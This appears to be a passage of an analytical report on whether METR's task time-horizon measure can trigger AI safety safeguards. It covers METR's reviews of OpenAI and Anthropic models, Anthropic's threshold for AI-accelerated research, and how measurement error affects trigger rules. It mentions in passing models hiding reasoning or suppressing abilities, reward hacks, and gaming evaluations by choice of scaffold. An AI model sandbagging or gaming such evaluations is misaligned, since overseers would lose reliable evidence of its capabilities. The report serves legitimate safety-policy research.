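- It gave the model up to 32 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, per attempt. More than 5 million brought only modest gains.
- It compared the horizon with other test results and with its staff's impressions of the model.

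Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which assured METR that it hadn't suppressed relevant abilities, hadn't trained the model to hide its reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. METR didn't verify these statements independently, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published assessment.

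METR's conclusion applied only for six months, and only if there was no break in the development trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. METR noted that it had been making projections from time horizons for only about eight months. The time horizon was an important part of the case for low risk, but METR did not commit OpenAI to adding any safeguard when a model's horizon reached a particular length.

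### Anthropic replaces the checkpoint

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The July 2026 revision does not use task length to define its threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy, a developer whose models cross a threshold should make a strong argument that the risks are under control.

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of competition. It had previously committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections could set the pace of AI development. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

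Another reason, Anthropic writes, is that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Asking for an argument leaves room for new evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument good enough, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide.

There are now two ways to meet the threshold for AI research. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

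1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
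3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. It doesn't mean doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic clarified this in April and revised the definition again in July, writing that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic had already included expected progress in its March 2025 policy, which said the company would count a projected increase in effective training compute. This measure combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. At an average growth rate of about 35-fold a year, two years of progress in one year would have been a roughly thousandfold increase.

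In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low partly because its own later evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key areas.

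### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR then examined whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys. The test results included results for models that Anthropic had not released.

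METR's main published measure was a combined test score, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than a time horizon. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone couldn't show whether the rate had doubled.

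The result also depended on the analysis. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the tests, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

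Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the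 threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. This was a personal opinion, and Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Cotra also estimated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves:

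1. Overall progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If better methods alone account for the doubling, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
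3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so keeping up the faster pace requires still more work. This brings the estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and staff reports may be too high. But tenfold is also the threshold METR had set a year earlier for dangerous research automation. METR's 2025 argument covered only the following six months, so Cotra's estimate doesn't contradict it. The estimate does show how quickly such an argument can go out of date.

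### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It did so in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

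Eight days earlier, Anthropic had written that it might meet the threshold imminently. Zinner compared the filings and found that the company had also become more open about how hard it is to notice acceleration. In October it warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened.

A test of finished models comes too late to give much warning, because the research that produced them is already done. A company that relies on expectations about future models can act earlier, but its decision is harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence that METR couldn't publish.

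The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which concerned the company's expected progress rather than this one model. Anthropic said it was still working out the implications of the decision.

Under the July policy, Anthropic's planned measures for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development work, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It must also obtain an outside review if a risk report covers models that cross the threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. People at Anthropic decide when the threshold applies, and no published number determines their decision.

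### Other frameworks

No published time horizon is a binding trigger in Anthropic's current policy or in the 2025 versions of the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and EU frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model that would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its "Critical" threshold required either a superhuman AI researcher or a sustained fivefold acceleration in model development.

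Google DeepMind used similar standards in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. One threshold would be met if AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Another would be met if using AI substantially accelerated AI progress.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define their own risk levels in terms of model capabilities and to justify those levels. A company could use a time horizon to define a level, but the code doesn't require one or set a length.

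Anthropic writes in its July 2026 policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that models would reach earlier, or that are easier to measure, and to attach less demanding safeguards to them.

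## Can a safeguard trigger rest on the number?

Outside reviewers have urged AI developers to put numbers in their safety thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy a score of 25% for defining its risk indicators quantitatively. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed them. A rule such as "add safeguards when the 50% horizon reaches 16 hours" seems to meet both demands. But Anterola, Ball and colleagues did not use METR's time horizon when they looked for a common threshold for automated AI research in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), because its task suite was close to saturation.

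A sceptic can argue against such a rule in four steps:

1. A trigger must fire before a danger arrives, but not long before.
2. A system's published horizon can move by a factor of two or more under defensible choices.
3. Errors of that size change which models cross the line.
4. So the level of the horizon can't carry the trigger by itself.

### How early a trigger must fire

Developers need time to build safeguards. Suppose a developer needs six months to protect its model weights against theft. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest horizon grows 3.2-fold in that time. The trigger would have to fire at less than a third of the dangerous horizon, even if every measurement were perfect.

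How much an early alarm matters depends on the safeguard. Keeping detailed records of what AI systems do is a small burden if a developer starts a year too soon, but halting development for a year is a large one. For biological weapons, developers have already accepted alarms that may be early. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold because tests couldn't rule this out, and that OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5.

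There may also be no single time horizon at which a model becomes dangerous. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a factor for how the developer releases it. The factor can be higher for open weights, which anyone can copy and strip of their protections, than for a model on the developer's own servers. The danger also depends on the user, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that company thresholds often fail to specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A threshold in hours would have to specify both the release method and the attacker's skill.

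The sceptic is therefore right that a trigger must fire early enough, but firing too early is a problem mainly when the safeguard is expensive.

### How far the figure moves

In METR's January 2026 post on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa wrote of having no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Claude Opus 4.6's published horizon of 12 hours fell to between five and six when METR left out public tasks and corrected for noise in the human times. Figures for the newest systems could therefore realistically be off by a factor of two. Figures for older systems, whose horizons were well inside the task suite's range, usually moved much less when METR changed its analysis.

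Part of the error is common to all systems. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that model's horizon rose by about 28%, and so did GPT-5's. METR could still compare the two models because the error affected both equally, but the error remains in full when a rule compares one system with a fixed number of hours.

### Three rules applied to real models

Consider a rule that requires safeguards at a horizon of eight hours. Opus 4.6 crosses the line at a 50% success rate and is far below it at 80%. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about ten months to reach eight hours. Naming the success rate in the rule removes this ambiguity, but several of METR's alternative calculations still fall on different sides of the line:

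| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Eight-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, published method | 12 hours | Fires |
| 50%, common slope for all systems | 8 hours 20 minutes | Fires |
| 50%, noise in human times removed | 7 hours 38 minutes | Does not fire |
| 50%, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | Does not fire |
| 80%, published method | 1 hour 10 minutes | Does not fire |

A more cautious rule might fire when the upper end of the 95% interval passes 16 hours, or 960 minutes. METR's figures for Opus 4.5 show what would have happened:

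| Suite | 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 | Upper end of interval | 16-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 289 minutes | 1,268 minutes | Fires |
| TH1.1 | 320 minutes | 729 minutes | Does not fire |

The estimate rose, but the trigger no longer fired, because the long tasks METR had added narrowed the interval and lowered its upper end. The new testing software didn't cause this, since the upper end on the old tasks was still 1,258 minutes with it. For GPT-5, by contrast, the revision raised the upper end from 281 minutes to 480, so a rule that fires when the upper end reaches eight hours would have applied to GPT-5 only on the new suite.

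A developer could instead ask how likely it is that a system has already crossed the line. Take a 16-hour line and Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. One rough method treats the logarithm of the true horizon as following a bell curve whose upper and lower halves have different widths:

1. Put half the probability below 12 hours and half above.
2. The upper end of the interval is ln(66/12) = 1.70 above the centre. On a bell curve this distance is 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation on the upper side is 0.87.
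3. The line is ln(16/12) = 0.29 above the centre, or 0.33 standard deviations.
4. A bell curve has about 37% of its area beyond that point.

By this calculation, the chance that Opus 4.6 had already crossed the line is about 37%, although its estimate is four hours below it.

The bootstrap interval doesn't strictly justify this calculation, because it describes how METR's estimate would vary with a different set of tasks, not how likely each possible true horizon is. The long upper tail could even be a reason to expect a lower true value. If a suite like this one sometimes gives estimates that are far too high, the published 12 hours may be one of them. One version of the bootstrap reverses the tails for this reason. On a logarithmic scale, it gives an interval of about 2.2 to 27 hours and a 25% chance that the horizon exceeds 16 hours.

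A proper probability would also account for what earlier systems suggested about this one, and for errors in the human times, which the interval leaves out. Moving the centre to METR's noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes, with the same relative spread as in the first calculation, lowers the chance to about 20%.

These examples support the sceptic only for systems near the line. On TH1.1, the upper end for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 106 minutes, so no reasonable correction would have put it above eight hours. If measurements can be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, it is uncertain which side of an eight-hour line a system is on when its measured horizon is between four and 16 hours. At the current pace, the best systems pass through that range in about seven months. That is long enough to matter, since Anthropic presented Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview within 134 days.

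The sceptic's conclusion therefore holds for a rule that only compares the latest published figure with a threshold. But there are several ways for a rule to allow for error.

### Fixing the test in advance

A developer could name the suite, the success rate and the fitting method before it tests a model. That would prevent anyone from choosing the most convenient calculation after seeing the results, and two evaluators would probably reach the same answer. The rule would also avoid much of the published uncertainty, because METR's interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the rule would depend only on how a system does on the named suite.

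The rule would also have to specify the scaffold. *How to game the METR plot* warns that developers could raise their horizons by training on the right subjects, but a trigger would give them a reason to score low. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's scaffold, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. A developer that could choose the scaffold might stay below a two-hour threshold without changing the model.

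A trigger rule that forbids changes to the measurement method also preserves the method's errors. A software error at METR raised its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 14.5, which would have set off a 14-hour trigger. If the rule allowed no corrections, the trigger would have stayed in effect after the error was found.

A fixed suite also saturates as models improve, and TH1.1 neared that point in only about four months. A developer can't simply convert its threshold to the next suite, because the change from TH1 to TH1.1 multiplied some horizons by 1.55 and others by 0.43.

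Setting the trigger relative to an earlier model would remove errors that affect both models equally. For example, the trigger could be twice GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks. Even this would have been unstable, because Opus 4.5 would have reached it on TH1, where its horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's, but not on TH1.1, where it was 1.5 times. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* objects more fundamentally to comparisons with earlier AI systems, because if each new model is acceptable as long as it is not much worse than the last, developers can gradually come to accept risks they would once have considered intolerable.

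### Setting the line low

A lower line can make up for both measurement error and the time needed to build safeguards. If L is the dangerous length, k the largest error the developer wants to allow for, m the months it needs and D the doubling time in months, the line should be at:

L / (k × 2^(m/D))

As an illustration, take a dangerous length of one working month, or 167 hours. Allow six months of preparation, a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler used for a shared error in human times. The line is then 167 / (2.3 × 3.2), or about 23 hours. It would give these warning times:

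| Error in the measured horizon | Time from alarm to danger | Time beyond the six months needed |
|---|---|---|
| Too short by a factor of 2.3 | 6 months | None |
| None | 10 months | 4 months |
| Too long by a factor of 2.3 | 15 months | 9 months |

The margin means the trigger will usually fire early, so that it doesn't fire late in the worst case. A larger margin would make it fire earlier still. If the margin were a factor of 5.5, the gap between Opus 4.6's estimate and the upper end of its interval, the line would be below ten hours. Public models, with horizons of up to 27 hours, have already passed both that line and the one set with the smaller margin.

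The calculation depends on L, and nobody has measured it. METR's 20 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a length it considered safe, not the length at which danger begins. If the estimate of L is wrong by a factor of four, measuring the models better won't correct that error.

A low threshold is also hard to defend once models have passed it and nothing bad has happened. Developers may conclude that they set it too low, as Anthropic did with the first abilities it chose as a trigger in 2023. They could be right, but models are expected to pass a threshold with a safety margin well before any harm appears, so the lack of harm is weak evidence that the margin was unnecessary.

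Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty barely rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. If the trigger line were in a similar flat stretch, a small gain in ability could take the horizon from far below the line to far above it, so a margin of several doublings might give very little warning.

### Acting on the upper end of the interval

A trigger based on the upper end of the interval requires safeguards unless the evidence shows that a system is probably below the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can meet it by paying for more tasks and more baseliners, which would improve the measurement for everyone.

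Anterola and colleagues propose something similar for biological weapons. Anthropic measured how much its models improved the plans people wrote, and set a twofold improvement as a warning sign. Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, just below that threshold, but the published results had no error bars, and the sample was so small that the score could easily have been above it. Under the proposal, evaluators would simulate many possible values for the uncertain quantities and compare the 90th percentile of the results with the threshold.

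The choice of percentile matters as much as the choice of threshold. On the two-sided bell curve used above for Opus 4.6, the 80th percentile is about 25 hours, the 90th is 37 and the 97.5th is 66. A 30-hour trigger would fire if it used the 90th or 97.5th percentile, but not if it used the 80th.

The upper end of the interval depends on the suite as well as the system. As TH1.1 neared saturation, the upper end grew from 2.3 times the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5.5 times for Opus 4.6. The interval therefore becomes widest as the best systems approach the threshold, when the developer has to decide. On a fully saturated suite, the upper end has no limit and the rule always fires. That is a defensible default if nobody can show that a system is safe, but the rule then no longer indicates how capable the system is.

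To prevent this, evaluators need tasks much longer than the line, so that they can see the success rate fall well below 50%. A system with a horizon of exactly 16 hours and a slope of 1 succeeds on 20% of its attempts at 64-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, as for Opus 4.6, its success rate falls to 20% only at about 160 hours. Cotra doubted in March 2026 that METR's evaluation team could write enough suitable tasks to measure the best systems through the end of the year. METR released a harder suite in November, but Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

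The rule would also need a provision for when the upper end falls back below the threshold. With a 16-hour threshold, it would have required safeguards for Anthropic's best measured model in December 2025, stopped requiring them in January when METR changed the task suite, and required them again in February for Opus 4.6. Security measures can't come and go like this. A developer could keep safeguards in place until two successive measurements put the upper end below the threshold, but false alarms would then last longer.

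### Acting on a projected date

Growth rates change less than levels when METR changes its method, so a developer could instead plan for the date when the trend will reach the threshold. The developer would then know months ahead when its safeguards had to be ready, and wouldn't depend on someone measuring each new model. METR warns that its results page isn't a complete record, and the May 2026 version listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

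A cautious developer could plan for the early end of the range of projected dates, much as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but projected dates also change. Kwa wrote that the original paper's trend put a one-month horizon in 2030. If the horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in the second half of 2027. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards for 2030 would have to bring them forward by more than two years. Individual forecasts can also be too high. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the year-end forecast from 24 hours to more than 100, far above the 27 hours that METR measured in November on different tasks.

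A projection also requires more of the measure than a fixed line does. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can usually tell us which of two models is better, but not by how much. A fixed line requires only that order and one point on the scale that corresponds to danger. A projected date assumes that the next doubling will take about as long as the last, so equal steps on the scale have to represent similar improvements. They do not in Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch.

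Anterola and colleagues use the rate of progress itself as the trigger, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their threshold is progress at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. They tested it on Claude Mythos Preview:

- Its score on Anthropic's version of the index was 161, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. This is a rate of 43.6 points a year.
- From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score had risen by 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
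- The ratio is 2.7, well below five.

The same data would have crossed a simple twofold threshold. Starting from Opus 4.6 also raises the ratio to 3.3, although the two models are then less than the required three months apart. A trigger based on a rate is therefore still uncertain near its threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which is just as inconclusive for a twofold threshold because it includes values on both sides of 2.

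Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a measured rate also comes late, because the newest model has yet to speed up any research.

### Using the number only to rule danger out

A developer could use a short horizon as evidence of safety without treating a long one as evidence of danger. Measurement error matters little when a system is far below the threshold. For example, METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not depend on how METR treated reward hacks or faulty tasks.

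This works only if a system's horizon does not greatly understate what it can do in practice. METR had reason to think its tests overstated practical ability, but Cotra gives examples that suggest the reverse. By early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had converted a large game to run on another system. The results were imperfect, but the work would have taken people weeks or months. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise instructions. A danger that consists mostly of such work could therefore arrive while the measured horizon still looks reassuring.

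The approach also stops helping once systems pass the safe length. Public models now have measured horizons of more than 20 hours, so METR's argument from November 2025 no longer rules out danger from them. To work as a trigger, the rule must require a specific response at that point. It could apply safeguards automatically whenever the developer can't rule out the danger, as Anthropic decided for Opus 4 and biological weapons. That is cautious, but the safeguards may take effect long before the danger is real.

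### Using the number to start a fuller assessment

A long horizon could instead require the developer to investigate. A false alarm would take up some weeks of researchers' time, so the threshold could be low and the measurement rough. The investigation could examine abilities that the task suite leaves out, as well as how the developer's own staff use the model.

Models keep improving during an investigation. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, and at the current pace the longest time horizon grows 1.6-fold in that time. The horizon that triggers an investigation therefore needs to be low enough to leave time for both the assessment and building the safeguards.

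The final decision would again depend on judgement. In its Anthropic assessment, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Evaluators with the same evidence might disagree about the result, which numerical thresholds were supposed to prevent. A developer could limit the problem by setting a deadline after which safeguards apply unless the assessment has ruled out the danger, so that an inconclusive assessment would not delay them indefinitely.

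### False alarms and missed alarms

How much error a trigger can tolerate depends on what its mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a system has crossed the dangerous line, F the cost of adding safeguards that weren't needed, and M the cost of lacking safeguards that were. Adding them wastes (1 − p) × F on average, while waiting costs p × M. Adding them is better when:

p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a missed alarm | Add safeguards when p is above |
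|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% |
| 3 times as high | 25% |
| 10 times as high | 9% |
| 100 times as high | 1% |

The three rough calculations put the probability that Opus 4.6 is over the 16-hour line at 20%, 25% and 37%. All three support acting if a missed alarm is ten times as bad as a false one, and waiting if the two are equally bad. They lead to different decisions only if a missed alarm is between 1.7 and four times as bad. This weakens the sceptic's case, because a very uncertain number can still support a clear decision when one mistake is much worse than the other.

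Developers shouldn't respond to every small probability with the most demanding safeguard, because false alarms can delay useful products, give less careful competitors time to catch up, and may make staff less willing to act on the next alarm. Simple safeguards, such as keeping records, are worth adding at a low probability, while a halt in development needs much stronger evidence. The same 37% could justify tighter security without justifying a halt. A series of thresholds that trigger increasingly demanding safeguards would therefore suit an imprecise measure better than a single threshold.

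The developer bears most of the burden of a false alarm, while a missed alarm could harm people who had no part in the decision. A developer that sets its own threshold therefore has an incentive to set it too high.

The harm from a missed alarm is hard to estimate. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempted attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each success. They consider this calculation infeasible for automated AI research, which has no historical precedent. They instead base their fivefold threshold on what the main companies have already accepted in their own policies. They describe it as a conservative minimum, meaning it should rarely fire without good reason. That makes it easier for every company to adopt, but it also raises the risk of firing late.

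### Whether task length tracks the danger

All these designs assume that a longer horizon means more danger. Nguyen and Fithian separate the question of how well METR estimates a horizon from the question of whether the horizon measures what people want to know. They give five conditions for the measure to be valid:

1. The tasks represent the real work that matters.
2. One number for a system's ability and one for a task's difficulty are enough to predict success.
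3. Human time means the same thing for every task, and evaluators measure it well.
4. Human time predicts how difficult tasks are for AI systems.
5. Equal increases in the horizon represent equal gains in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the last two and assumed the first three. More data can help with several of the five. More baseliners would improve the human times, and more long tasks would narrow the intervals, as they did for Opus 4.5. But adding thousands of tasks of the same kind would not show that the tasks represent the work an AI would have to do to pose a danger.

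If METR timed a thousand people on a thousand software tasks and found that a system had a horizon of 12 hours, give or take ten minutes, a developer would know that the system had crossed an eight-hour line. The developer still wouldn't know whether it could earn money by fraud, hide from investigators, or choose a promising direction for research. For the same reason, a narrower interval doesn't answer Witkin's objection that METR's tasks are unlike real work. The failure of AI systems to design useful tests for METR, which Newsroom America reported, is a concrete reason for concern.

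Researchers could directly study how time horizons relate to speed-ups from automating AI research. Kwa writes that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires data on how long people spend instructing AI systems, waiting for them, checking their work and writing code themselves. Screen recordings could supply this data. Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. A better system may need help half as often, but each remaining failure may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

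Longer projects may need a different scale. Cotra reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time. A project that a team can split into hundreds of independent parts would then count as short. This measure might be a better guide to difficulty, but evaluators would still have to show that it tracks a particular danger.

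Anterola and colleagues' analysis of biological weapons shows why a high score on one part of a task can mislead. They describe an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, from planning to obtaining materials and releasing the agent. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning the attack successfully and a 1% chance of completing the other stages, so the whole attack has a 0.5% chance of success. An AI system that made the planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 1%. A more precise test of planning wouldn't change that. If AI began to help with the physical stages, the risk could rise much further while the planning score stayed the same.

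If a danger requires a long piece of software work and a system almost always fails at such work, its time horizon is good evidence that it can't yet cause that danger on its own. If the system succeeds, the software is no longer the obstacle, and the developer has to test the other stages.
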